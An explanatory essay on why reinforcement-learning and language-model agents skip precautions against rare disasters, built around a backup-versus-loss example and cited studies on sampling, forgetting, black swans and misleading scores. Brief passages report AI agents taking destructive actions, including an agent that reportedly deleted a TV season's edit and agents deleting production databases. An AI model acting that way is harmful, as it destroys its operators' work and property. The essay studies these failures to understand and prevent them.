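# Why AI agents neglect rare disasters when they optimize short-term scores

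## What neglect of rare disasters is, and a worked example

An AI agent neglects rare disasters when it skips a worthwhile precaution because the event that precaution guards against seldom or never occurred in the runs used to train or score the agent. These precautions are mostly routine, such as backing up a database or keeping some cash in reserve. Each uses a few resources every time but helps only when something goes badly wrong, so an agent that skips them looks slightly better than one that takes them, usually for a long time.

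### Agents and how they learn

An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts on it and observes the result. It chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, which is often a neural network. One run of a task from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in it is the return. Designers often use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, to make later rewards count for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ before it is added to the return. With γ = 0.99, a loss a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

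A reinforcement-learning agent learns its policy by trial and error. It starts by acting more or less at random, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy as episodes come in. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the oldest such algorithms, REINFORCE, which makes actions more probable if they led to high reward and less probable if they led to low reward. The aim is the highest average return, E[Σ γᵗRₜ], where Rₜ is the reward at step t and the average E runs over all the episodes that the policy might produce. The algorithm has only a sample of those episodes, and a precaution improves the return only in sampled episodes where the disaster occurred. (*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), reports a similar dependence on sampling for rare correct actions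 in small puzzle-playing models.) Much of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that imitates the real environment so that the agent's mistakes do no real harm, but that includes only the disasters its builders put in.

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools over many steps, such as searching files or running commands, and reads the results. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers first train the model to predict text from the web, then often to imitate demonstrations written by people, then to give answers that people prefer. In that last stage, each episode is a single response. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks is newer. The model receives a reward for finishing the task, perhaps smaller ones for progress, and otherwise nothing. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a move from instantaneous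 rewards to the return of an entire trajectory, which in principle suits precautions, since their benefits come long after they are taken. Still, a model may have read many accounts of server failures but practiced only on tasks where no server failed.

### The running example

A service earns 10 units per episode. The agent running the service can spend 1 unit on a backup before each episode starts. A disaster strikes during the episode with probability 0.001, causing a loss of 5,000 units without the backup and no loss with it. There is no discounting.

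| | Ordinary episode (999 in 1,000) | Disaster episode (1 in 1,000) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the backup | 10 | −4,990 | 5 |
| With the backup | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Without the backup, the service earns an average of 10 − 0.001 × 5,000 = 5 per run. The disaster happens in only 1 run in 1,000, but it halves the average income.

A precaution that prevents the whole loss is worth taking when the probability of the disaster times the loss exceeds the precaution's price. Here that product is 5 and the price is 1, so an agent that put the probability at 0.0002, a fifth of its true value, would still expect the backup to break even. At 0.0001, the agent would value the backup at half a unit and skip it.

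Skipping a precaution is neglect only if taking it would have raised the average, judged beforehand by the true probabilities. If the disaster caused a loss of 500 instead of 5,000, the average would be 9.5 without the backup and 9 with it, so a sensible agent would skip the backup. It would still lose 500 occasionally, but that loss would not show that the decision was wrong. An agent that skips the backup when the possible loss is 5,000 has neglected the disaster, even if it gets through the year unharmed.

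In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied a close real counterpart from mobile computing. Some services run on small servers near the user, such as at a cellular base station, and must move as the user moves. In the simulations, a server fails with probability 0.01 in each time slot. In the version with three servers, a failure carries a penalty of 4,000 units, while ordinary delays carry penalties of between 2 and 10. The operator can keep a backup on another server, but storing and moving it also adds a penalty. Siew and colleagues count failures as rare events worth planning for if the system can reach them and if together they make a sizeable difference to the expected return. A disaster with a penalty of 500 in the running example would meet the first condition but hardly the second.

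### Why neglect need not be a taste for risk

*R2L* (2025), a paper on more reliable objectives, observes that classical reinforcement learning optimizes the expected return. The ordinary agent is therefore risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes the average return and puts no extra weight on bad outcomes. If its beliefs are correct, it compares an average return of 9 with the backup to 5 without it, and chooses the backup. An agent that dislikes risk has even more reason to choose it. To skip the backup with correct beliefs, an agent would have to give up 4 units of average return for a 99.9% chance of one extra unit, which would be a strange preference. When an agent does skip the backup, it more likely believes the disaster to be rarer or less harmful than it is, or maximizes a score that leaves out or distorts the loss.

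*R2L* proposes maximizing the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold, a method that can illustrate an error of scoring. In the running example, a threshold of 8 favors the backup, because the protected service exceeds it in every episode. With a threshold of 9.5, the agent would skip the backup, because the unprotected service exceeds it in 99.9% of episodes and the protected one never does. The agent would do this even if it knew the true odds exactly, so the fault would lie with whoever chose 9.5.

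Bagnell, Schneider and Zanette (2026) point out in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that two policies with the same mean reward can differ widely in their chances of a rare outcome, though they focus on unusually good outcomes. In the running example, the average return is enough to justify the backup, which costs 1 and raises that average by 4. If the backup cost 6, the average would be 4 with it and 5 without. A risk-neutral agent would rightly decline it, but an operator whom a loss of 5,000 would bankrupt might reasonably pay for it. Objectives such as CVaR at 1%, the average return over the worst 1% of episodes, suit that operator.

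Accepting a risk and being ignorant of it are easy to confuse in practice. Siew and colleagues let each user set a risk tolerance between 0 and 1 after training. The higher the number, the more often their program uses a "risk-taking" policy instead of the one that learned about failures. But the risk-taking policy was trained with no failures and no backup option, so a user who states a high tolerance gets an agent that is ignorant of the risk rather than one that accepts it. In their results, the average cost rises with the stated tolerance, so the user loses money on average as well as safety.

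### Four situations that need different remedies

Suppose the training record holds 20,000 episodes and the disaster struck in 20 of them. The record contains information about the disaster, but the learning algorithm has to give it the right weight. One way to do this is importance sampling, which draws the disaster more often than it occurs and down-weights it so that the averages stay correct. Siew and colleagues did this, and their agent learned to place backups. An otherwise ordinary learner that could also buy backups, but met failures at their true rate, ended with higher average costs. They explain that such a learner "may decide that the storage cost isn't worth having backups". Their results fit this explanation only loosely, since they also report that the ordinary learners ended up with uniform or random policies and moved services needlessly. The experiment is therefore good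 evidence that scarce failures can spoil learning, but it doesn't show that an agent considered a backup and rejected it.

A record of 200 episodes may well contain no disasters, and a simulator built without server failures will never produce one. The disaster is then unseen, meaning that it is possible but absent from everything the agent learned from. An agent that trusts such a record compares 10 with 9 and drops the backup. Neither down-weighting nor up-weighting disasters makes a difference, because the record contains none. Somebody has to write the disaster into the simulator or set a minimum probability for it. Siew and colleagues trained one learner without any failures, and it had the highest costs when failures occurred. But they had also removed backups from its available actions, so it could not have prepared for failures even if it had expected them.

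An agent may also know of the disaster only from description. The operating manual might state that servers of this type fail about once in 1,000 runs and that a failure costs 5,000. The agent then has every number it needs to decide whether to buy a backup, but it still has to use them. A language model might quote the failure rate correctly, even work out the two averages when someone asks, and still begin the job without a backup. More data on failure rates would help little, so the remedy has to change what the agent does with what it has read. This situation can overlap with the unseen disaster, and for language-model agents it probably often does, because the disaster appears in the model's training text but not in the tasks on which it practised.

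The hardest case is a disaster that nobody has thought of, including the designers and the author of the manual. There is no probability to multiply by a loss, so the rule from the running example cannot settle whether a given precaution is worth taking. The omission is hard to call neglect except in hindsight. Designers can still take precautions that help against many kinds of trouble, such as keeping reserves or having the agent prefer steps it can undo, but they can't use the example's fixed numbers to decide how far to go.

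### Preparing and reacting

Preparedness means giving up some short-term score to take precautions before there is any sign of a disaster. Reacting well once the disaster has begun is a separate skill, and an agent can have one without the other. In training, making the backup lowers the agent's score in every episode, including the 999 in which it isn't needed, but the agent practises recovery only in the episodes where something breaks.

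Skilled repair would narrow the gap. If it halved the loss to 2,500, the unprotected service would average 7.5, still below the 9 it averages with the backup. Repair would have to bring the loss under 1,000 before going unprotected gave the higher average. The comparison also assumes that the backup always works. A backup that works half the time gives an average of 6.5, and one that works one time in five does no better than having no backup.

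According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an AI agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish competition show in 2026. The backup system had also failed. The raw footage survived, but recutting the season from it took months of editing. The broadcaster, TV4, attributed the mishap to "the human factor" and not to AI. The published facts give little evidence of how the agent weighed its options, but they do show that recovery can take far more work than maintaining a working backup.

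### Longer runs and more agents

Suppose the probability of 0.001 in the running example comes from a one in 100,000 chance of disaster at each of 100 steps. If the agent runs for 1,000 steps instead, the chance of a disaster rises to about 1%. The backup then averts an expected loss of about 50 instead of 5, and we can assume it still lowers the score by 1. A precaution that was not worth taking for a ten-minute job can become worth taking for a week-long one, but an agent that learned its habits on short jobs may continue to skip it.

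If a thousand copies of the service each run one episode a day, there will be one disaster a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The averages per episode are still 5 and 9, so the wrong policy loses 4,000 units a day across the thousand copies. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the general form of this calculation, with a separate probability for each query, to work out how likely a deployed model is to produce some harmful output at least once. The paper's concern is that developers test on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

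That arithmetic treats the disasters as independent, which may understate the risk. Copies of one agent share a policy, so if one skips the backup, they all do. If a single power cut hits all thousand copies once in a thousand days, the average loss is the same as before, but 5 million units are lost at once.

Some rare disasters also start with the agent. A language model picks its words and commands partly by chance, so once in a great many runs, the same instructions can lead to something destructive. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent deleting a production database. It notes that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, a one-in-a-billion failure could still happen many times.

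Use has not reached that scale, but it is growing fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that over 10% of users had three or more agents running at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that in November the evaluation group METR found leading models able to finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that such figures measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long the agent runs. The figures are also for tasks at which a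 model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. METR does not report a figure for 99% because an accurate one would need many more tasks. The disaster in the running example is ten times rarer than the failures that a 99% figure would allow.

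## Why learning from sampled episodes misses rare disasters

An agent that learns only from experience has to experience a disaster before it can learn anything about it. In the running example, each unprotected episode has a probability p = 0.001 of disaster. If episodes are independent, the chance of no disaster in n unprotected episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 61% for 500 episodes, 37% for 1,000 and 5% for 3,000.

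Half of learners meet their first disaster within 693 unprotected episodes. The average wait is longer, at 1,000 episodes, because a few learners wait several thousand. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. If the chance of an accident on each drive is p, a learner needs on average at least 1/p sample drives to see one. Episodes with the backup don't shorten the wait, because the service earns 9 in them whether or not the disaster strikes.

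### Right on average, wrong for most learners

Suppose 1,000 separate learners each run the service for 500 episodes without the backup, and each uses its average return to estimate the value of doing so. One disaster in those 500 episodes lowers a learner's average by 5,000/500, or 10 units.

| Disasters seen in 500 episodes | Share of learners | Estimated average without the backup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
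| 0 | 61% | 10 | Drop the backup |
| 1 | 30% | 0 | Keep it |
| 2 or more | 9% | −10 or lower | Keep it |

Averaged over all the learners, the estimate is close to the correct value of 5. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. But no single learner estimates 5, because 500 episodes can only produce estimates of 10, 0, −10 and so on. Most learners estimate 10, compare it with the 9 they would earn with the backup, and drop the backup. The average is correct only because the other 39% overestimate the danger by a factor of two or more. If the learners pooled their records, they would have about 500 disasters in 500,000 episodes, and nearly all of them would choose correctly.

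More data generally reduces the share of learners who choose wrongly, but just past 5,000 episodes that share jumps from 0.7% to 4% before falling again. Up to 5,000 episodes, seeing one disaster is enough to justify the backup. Beyond that, one disaster gives an estimated rate below 0.0002, the break-even rate for the backup, so learners who have seen exactly one drop the backup, as do those who have seen none.

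Small samples can also make an agent too careful. If the loss from a disaster were only 500 units, the backup would not be worth buying, yet a learner that met one disaster in 100 episodes would estimate an average loss of 5 units per episode and buy it. About one learner in ten would make this mistake. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes a related problem in deep reinforcement learning, where agents overestimate the risk of failure, stop exploring and settle on overly cautious policies. That pattern probably depends on failures being common early in training, when an unskilled agent causes many of them. A disaster that comes from outside once in 1,000 episodes is no more common early in training than later.

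Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show why raising the penalty for accidents is a poor fix for neglect. An accident with probability p and penalty r lowers the average return by pr. If ordinary returns lie between −1 and 1, r must be much larger than 1/p before the average return favors careful driving. But the variance of the return grows roughly as pr². In the running example, the variance is about 25,000, which gives a standard deviation of 158, and the learner must detect a difference of 4. After 1,000 unprotected episodes, the standard error of its estimate is still 5. Doubling the penalty doubles both the accident's effect on the average and the standard deviation, so the effect is no easier to detect. If the record contains no accidents, the size of the penalty makes no difference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore leave safety out of the learned part of their system and enforce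 it with fixed constraints.

### What happens inside a training run

Algorithms such as REINFORCE don't estimate two averages and then pick the higher. They change the policy a little after each batch of episodes, in the direction that would have raised the return in that batch. That direction is the gradient. Suppose the agent makes the backup with probability q. If the batch contains protected and unprotected episodes in that proportion, the estimated gradient is

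q(1 − q) × (average return with the backup − average return without it),

where a positive number makes the backup more likely. The true difference between the averages is 9 − 5 = 4.

A gradient estimated from sampled episodes can be exactly right on average even though nearly every update moves the policy the wrong way. If an agent learns from batches of 20 episodes and still makes the backup half the time, ten episodes in each batch are unprotected. In about 99 batches out of 100, none of those ten meets a disaster. The average return with the backup minus the average without it is then 9 − 10 = −1, and the update makes the backup less likely. In the remaining batch, one unprotected episode returns −4,990, which lowers the unprotected average to −490 and makes the difference 499. Over 100 batches, the differences add up to 499 − 99 = 400 in favor of the backup, or 4 per batch.

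The one update that favors the backup moves the policy as far as 499 ordinary batches would from the same starting point. It also affects unrelated behavior, because REINFORCE multiplies the return of the whole episode by a term for every action in it. If the agent wrote its log files in an unusual format during the disaster episode, the update discourages that format along with skipping the backup. The ordinary batches that follow gradually reverse the correction. With enough training, the next disaster usually arrives before the correction is gone, so the plain algorithm tends to learn to make the backup eventually. Many runs are too short for this. If the agent skips the backup half the time, 100 batches contain 1,000 unprotected episodes, and 37% of such runs include no disaster, so every update opposes the backup.

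Engineers limit the size of updates because very large ones destabilize training, but the limit can also shrink a disaster's effect on what the agent learns. If the training code caps each update at ten times the ordinary size, and one batch in 100 contains a disaster, then 99 batches each push the agent away from the backup by 1 and the disaster batch pushes it toward the backup by only 10. The agent learns to drop the backup, and longer training doesn't change that.

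GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, has a similar effect in this example. It scores each attempt in a group at the same task by subtracting the group's average return and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In an ordinary group of 20 attempts, half of them protected, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the difference of 1 becomes a push of 2 against the backup. In a group with one disaster, the standard deviation is about 1,090, so the difference of 499 becomes a push of 0.46 in favor of the backup. A disaster with a loss of 5 million would produce almost the same push, because the standard deviation grows with the loss. Some variants of GRPO avoid this problem by leaving out the division.

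Liu and Feng (2022) describe the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. Let ρ be the share of samples that carry useful information about safety, and suppose that all other samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. An estimator that uses every sample and one that uses only the informative samples then both give the right gradient on average. Suppose also that the typical size of a sample's contribution is the same for both kinds of sample, which Liu and Feng think is plausible early in training. The variance of the all-sample estimator is then at least 1/ρ times that of the informative-only estimator, or at least 1,000 times for ρ = 0.001.

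The running example departs from these assumptions because its ordinary episodes do have an effect on average, and they make matters worse by pushing the learner in the wrong direction. A learner could use disaster episodes only, or draw them more often than they occur, as Siew and colleagues did, but someone has to choose which episodes to include. Liu and Feng warn that a self-driving car needs to learn from near misses, in which it avoided a crash, as well as from crashes. In the running example, a near miss is an episode in which the disaster struck and the backup saved the service. It returns 9 like any other protected episode, so a designer who searches the records for large losses will not find it.

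A different search method may help with part of this. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet and André, 2021) found that gradient methods struggled when significant events were rare, while an evolution strategy was unaffected. An evolution strategy scores whole policies and keeps the better ones. The rare events in the study were rewards, such as finding a willing partner. If an evolution strategy scores an unprotected policy on 500 episodes without a disaster, the policy will still get a score of 10.

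### How success erases its own lesson

Suppose the corrections succeed and the agent now makes the backup in 95% of episodes. A batch of 20 then contains one unprotected episode on average, and a loss appears about once in 1,000 batches instead of once in 100. Episodes that reinforce skipping the backup become rarer at the same rate, so the rarity of losses alone need not undo the habit. But a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, and updates made for other reasons keep changing them. If those changes make the agent skip the backup more often, there is little to correct it without new losses in the data.

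*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studied how deep Q-networks (DQNs) forget catastrophes. A DQN is a neural network that estimates the future return of each available action, and it typically trains on a buffer of recent experience. Once the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, new experience gradually pushes examples of it out of the buffer. Keeping every past experience only delays the problem, because catastrophes become an ever smaller share of the training data. A learner that stores a separate value for each situation in a table doesn't forget in this way, because the value of a situation doesn't change when the learner stops visiting it.

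The simplest test was a game called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right, earning more reward the higher she stands, but falls to her death if she goes over the edge. The right policy is to turn back near the top. A DQN learned this quickly, but as training continued it began always moving right. The rewards it kept collecting all favored going uphill, and the falls that showed the danger had become scarce. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

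Lipton and colleagues' remedy was a second network, the fear model, which predicts whether a catastrophe is near. They trained it on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states from two permanent stores. They then multiplied its prediction by a chosen "fear factor" and subtracted the result from the DQN's learning target. On Adventure Seeker, every agent with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. Scores rose in all three Atari games they tested, but in Seaquest the agent died about as often as before. Without a fear model, a DQN that was shown its past catastrophes more often did no better than the ordinary DQN.

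The method transfers only partly to precautions such as backups. Falling off a hill has visible warning signs a few steps ahead, but in the running example the only warning sign is the missing backup. Suppose the agent makes the backup half the time. A fear model trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases would then put the danger of an unprotected episode at about two in three, instead of the true one in 1,000. With a high enough fear factor, the agent would make the backup, but it would also do so when the loss is 500 and the backup isn't worth making. Lipton and colleagues prove that fear reduces return only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone. That condition fails when the loss is 500, because the best policy then always goes unprotected. The fear model also needs examples, so it can preserve what the agent learned from past disasters but can't teach it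 about unseen ones.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) recorded the forgetting in more detail in *Trial without Error*. They trained agents on Atari games while a person blocked any move that would cause a catastrophe, defined in Pong as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. After four and a half hours, a classifier that imitated the person's decisions took over. Comparison agents faced only penalties once the person had left. In Pong, the penalty was larger than any score an agent could earn in a game. These agents learned to avoid most catastrophes, but their catastrophe rate never seemed to be heading for zero.

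To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophe. While the agent was still learning, it made 0.012 attempts per episode if it chose its moves partly at random, and 0.079 if it always took its top-rated move. With learning switched off, it made 0.003 attempts per episode with random moves and none without them. Randomness was therefore not the main cause, since removing it led to more attempts while the agent was learning. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered Pong, the probability of a catastrophic action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning fixes the agent's current policy in place, so it helps only if that policy is a good one.

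As the agent learned to avoid catastrophes, the overseer also had fewer examples of them to collect. Early in the Pong experiment, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and collecting the 120 examples that the classifier needed took about four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate dropped to about one in 100,000, and collecting 120 examples would have taken a person 110 days.

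These experiments are about a decade old and used small networks and simple games, but related kinds of forgetting persist. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tested learners in environments that changed during training. Algorithms with safety constraints had lower safety costs than an ordinary learner but forgot more. Algorithms designed to retain old skills, but without safety measures, often compromised safety. In one set of tests, Safe EWC, a hybrid of the two approaches, had the lowest safety cost and forgot less than all but one of the other algorithms, but it also earned less reward.

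*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) is about language models that lose their safety training during later fine-tuning. In the experiments, Mistral and Qwen models were trained first on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, then on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. An objective designed to withstand later changes preserved more of both models' safety scores. This is only indirect evidence about preparedness, since refusing a harmful request is a different skill from making a backup, but the cases are similar in that ordinary instructions seldom call for a refusal and ordinary episodes never reward a backup.

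### When more data does not help

A learner that has avoided a disaster only by luck will encounter it if it continues long enough. In *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) examine an error that is harder to correct. They argue that black swans, which are rare events with grave consequences, can arise even in an unchanging world when people misjudge how likely an event is and how much harm it does. People usually blame black swans on unpredictable changes in the world.

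Their account uses three Markov decision processes, which are formal descriptions of a world's states, the available actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. The first describes the real world, the second describes the world as a person perceives it, with distorted probabilities and rewards, and the third is what an agent estimates from data that has passed through that perception. A combination of state and action is a black swan if its probability is small but positive in the real world and zero in the perceived one, and if perception shrinks the loss by more than a set amount, C.

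Lee and colleagues write about human perception, but training pipelines can distort the world in the same two ways. A simulator built without server failures gives them zero probability. Reward clipping shrinks losses. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues used an algorithm that converted every reward to +1 or −1, so no penalty could outweigh the points an agent might collect in a game. The learner that saw 500 quiet episodes, by contrast, made an estimation error. Lee and colleagues prove that estimation errors vanish as data accumulates, but the agent then converges on the perceived world, not the real one. More episodes in a simulator without disasters therefore can't correct the agent's estimate.

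They also derive a lower bound on the remaining gap between a policy's perceived value and its real value. Up to a constant factor, the gap is at least

[(R_max − R_bs) ε_min − R_bs ε_bs] × (R_max − R_bs) × C / R_max².

Here R_max is the largest possible loss, and R_bs is the smallest loss that counts as a black swan. ε_min is the smallest probability of any black swan, and ε_bs is the probability below which an event counts as rare. The bound rises when perception shrinks losses more, when a wider range of losses qualifies as black swans, and when the least likely black swan is more probable.

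Lee and colleagues say that the bound holds only under specific conditions, and these are demanding. If the expression in square brackets is negative, the formula puts no limit on the gap. Since ε_min cannot exceed ε_bs, the expression is positive only if R_bs is less than half of R_max, so black swans must cover more than half the range of possible losses. The bound also applies to how badly the agent misjudges a policy, not to how much it loses by choosing the wrong one. If the disaster in the running example caused a loss of 500 units, an agent that gave it probability zero would value the unprotected service at 10 instead of 9.5, but would still be right to skip the backup.

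Another of their theorems states how many steps an agent must take to meet a black swan with a given probability. If the black swan has a probability of 0.001 per step and the target is 50%, the printed formula gives a negative number of steps. The proof uses the probability that the first encounter comes at exactly step n, but it should use the probability that it comes by step n. That probability is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability per step. Setting it to 50% gives n = 693, the number of episodes at the start of this section.

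### The one-step theorem and the insurance example

Lee and colleagues' first theorem is that distorted perception does not change the best policy when there is only one step. They conclude that a short horizon may reduce the influence of human irrationality. This would be reassuring about the backup, which the agent chooses once at the start of each episode, if it were true in general, but an insurance example in the same paper seems to contradict it. A person faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 and can avoid it by paying a premium of 15. Going without insurance costs 10 on average, so someone who minimizes average cost would decline. According to the paper, most people would pay, so distorted perception reverses the decision even though there is only one choice to make.

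The theorem conflicts with the insurance example because its proof assigns each action one fixed reward. Under that assumption, a distortion that preserves the order of rewards also preserves the best action. Lee and colleagues apply this to the insurance case by pointing out, correctly, that people still rank losing 1,000 below losing 15, and losing 15 below losing nothing. But the choice is between a certain loss of 15 and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so it depends on how heavily the person weighs the 1%. Replacing the gamble with its average loss of 10 doesn't remove the conflict, because the theorem then implies that people decline the insurance, while in the example they buy it.

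The paper models the insurance decision as a two-step process with three states, and its third theorem shows that distorted probabilities can change the best policy in a process of that size. The theorems are therefore consistent with the example unless someone applies the one-step result to gambles.

A second conflict is harder to remove. In cumulative prospect theory, the psychological model the paper draws on, the usual explanation for insurance is that people overweight small probabilities. Under Lee and colleagues' formal definition, people underweight rare losses and also feel large losses less, in proportion, than small ones. Someone who fitted that definition would feel that the risk of going uninsured was less than two-thirds as bad as the premium, and would decline insurance even more readily than a person who calculated correctly.

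Even so, underweighting is the distortion that leads to neglect. An agent that underweights the disaster's probability by more than a factor of five will skip the backup, and it can make that mistake in a single decision.

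## How short-term scores reward agents that do not prepare

Designers who choose agents by score can end up with one that ignores a disaster, even if they know exactly how likely the disaster is. A score from a short record includes all the points lost to maintaining the backup and usually none of the points the backup would save in a disaster. The problem arises even when the agents' policies are fixed and the designer only has to pick one.

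### Picking the top scorer

Suppose a designer tests 100 agents for 100 episodes each. Fifty always make the backup and fifty never do. Every prepared agent scores 900. An unprepared agent has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of meeting no disaster and scoring 1,000. If it meets one, it scores −4,000. On average, about 45 unprepared agents tie for first place, the 50 prepared agents come next, and about five unprepared agents come last. A prepared agent can come first only if all 50 unprepared agents meet a disaster, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵¹.

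If the designer keeps the higher-scoring half and makes two copies of each, about 90 of the next 100 agents are unprepared. Around 81 of those will have clean records in the next test, more than enough to fill all 50 places, so no prepared agent is left after two rounds. The survivors averaged 10 units per episode in their tests but will average 5 in use, while the original mixture would have averaged 7.

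Pooling the agents' records would have prevented this, as it would have for the 1,000 learners in the previous section. Ranking the agents individually loses the information about disasters in those records, because the disasters lower the scores only of agents that the designer then discards.

Comparing many candidates also makes long tests less reliable. In a test of just under 5,000 episodes, one unprepared agent beats a prepared one 0.7% of the time. With 50 unprepared agents, the best one wins 29% of the time, because only one of the 50 has to get through the test without a disaster. If each agent is tested on 3,000 episodes instead, the best of the 50 wins 92% of the time. Developers select agents this way whenever they keep the best of several training runs or the prompt with the highest benchmark score.

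### Losses beyond the horizon

Discounting can make an agent skip the backup even if it has perfect information. The running example has no discounting, but suppose the service runs for thousands of steps and the designer sets γ to 0.99. A loss of 5,000 that is 1,000 steps away then counts for 5,000 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.2. The agent would not give up 1 unit now to prevent that loss, even if it were certain to happen. If the disaster has a probability of 0.001, the backup is worth that unit only when the disaster would come within about 160 steps. With γ at 0.999, the limit rises to about 1,600 steps.

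This agent has the odds right, and skipping the backup is the right choice if the operator cares that little about what happens 1,000 steps from now. But designers often choose γ to keep training stable, so its value may not reflect how much anyone thinks a later outage matters.

Ending training episodes early can remove the loss from the agent's score. Suppose the disaster can happen only after step 500, perhaps because a disk takes that long to fill, and every training episode stops at step 200. The unprotected service then earns 10 in every episode, regardless of γ or how many episodes the agent runs. This is true even if the simulator models the full disk perfectly, because no episode lasts long enough for the disk to fill.

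Designers can compensate by adding an estimate of the final state's value to the last reward, so that a service that ends the episode with a fresh backup scores higher than one without a backup. But the easiest source for that estimate is the score so far, which ranks the service without a backup higher.

### The scoreboard in Freeciv

In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) measured how often the current score is misleading in eight strategy games. They took pairs of saved positions, played each position to the end several times, and called a pair a scoreboard trap if the position with the higher current score had the worse average outcome. Traps made up 8% of pairs in backgammon and 68% in Othello. In Freeciv, an open-source game in which players build cities, research technologies and fight wars, they made up 26% of pairs overall, with 55% in the first tenth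 of the game and 8% in the last.

Six language models, including GPT-6 Astra, picked the better position in 26% to 34% of Freeciv traps, which is worse than guessing. Warning them that scores can mislead raised the best result to 38%. They were right on 77% to 82% of the other pairs, so they probably relied heavily on the score. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model as a judge, with the outcomes of the replayed games as labels. It was right on 77.5% of traps and 88% of other pairs. In a smaller comparison, a judge trained on replay outcomes got 61% of traps right, while one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for the same pairs got 39%.

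They then trained a playing agent, based on the model Qwen3-8B, against three of the game's built-in players. They rewarded one version only for the final score, one for gains on the scoreboard, and one for gains in the judge's estimate. Training started from positions 20 turns before the end of the game and moved back to 40, 80 and then the full 120 turns. For the full game, they also tried two mixed rewards that shifted to the judge-based reward around turn 35.

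| Reward in training | Points gained in the 80-turn phase | Points gained in the 120-turn phase | Final score, full game | Games in which the agent was eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 5.0 | 2.9 | 23.2 | 4.2% |
| Scoreboard | 0.8 | 4.9 | 23.3 | 3.5% |
| Judge | 8.9 | 2.8 | 21.3 | 9.7% |
| Scoreboard, then judge | – | 5.2 | 22.4 | 6.0% |
| Final score, then judge | – | 5.2 | 23.4 | 4.0% |

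In the 80-turn phase, where traps were common, training on the judge's reward produced the largest gain, and training on the scoreboard produced almost none. Some of the largest gain may be catching up, because each agent continued from its own earlier training. In the previous phase, the agent trained on the judge's reward had gained only 3.6 points, compared with 7.1 for the agent trained on final scores.

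Over the full game, the advantage disappears. The best mixed reward beat the plain scoreboard by less than a tenth of a point, and the agent trained only on the judge was eliminated almost three times as often as the one trained on the scoreboard. Elimination is the closest thing to a disaster in these games. The study therefore provides strong evidence that a visible score can be a poor measure of a position, but only weak support for the idea that a more farsighted reward makes an agent safer.

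Scoreboard traps also differ from rare disasters because they mostly involve late but common payoffs. Liu and colleagues replayed each position eight times, so a disaster with a probability of 0.001 per game would appear in the replays of fewer than one position in 100. Even then, it might not affect the judge's training, because Liu and colleagues used a pair of replayed positions only if their average outcomes differed by more than two standard errors. One huge loss in eight otherwise similar replays shifts the average by only about one standard error.

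### Urgent events and greedy steps

Emergencies can also distract agents from projects with delayed benefits. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAGA* that language-model agents that plan everything in a single output overreact to events such as an approaching army and neglect granaries and marketplaces, which draw on the same city production but help more slowly. The researchers' agent, SAGA, writes separate plans for different areas and passes them to six specialist controllers, so an emergency can change the military plan without stopping construction.

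Over ten runs of a Freeciv-based game, SAGA averaged 16.3 buildings after 150 turns, while the five agents it competed with averaged between 1.9 and 7.5. SAGA also had the highest average score, but its lead over the two strongest rivals was not statistically significant.

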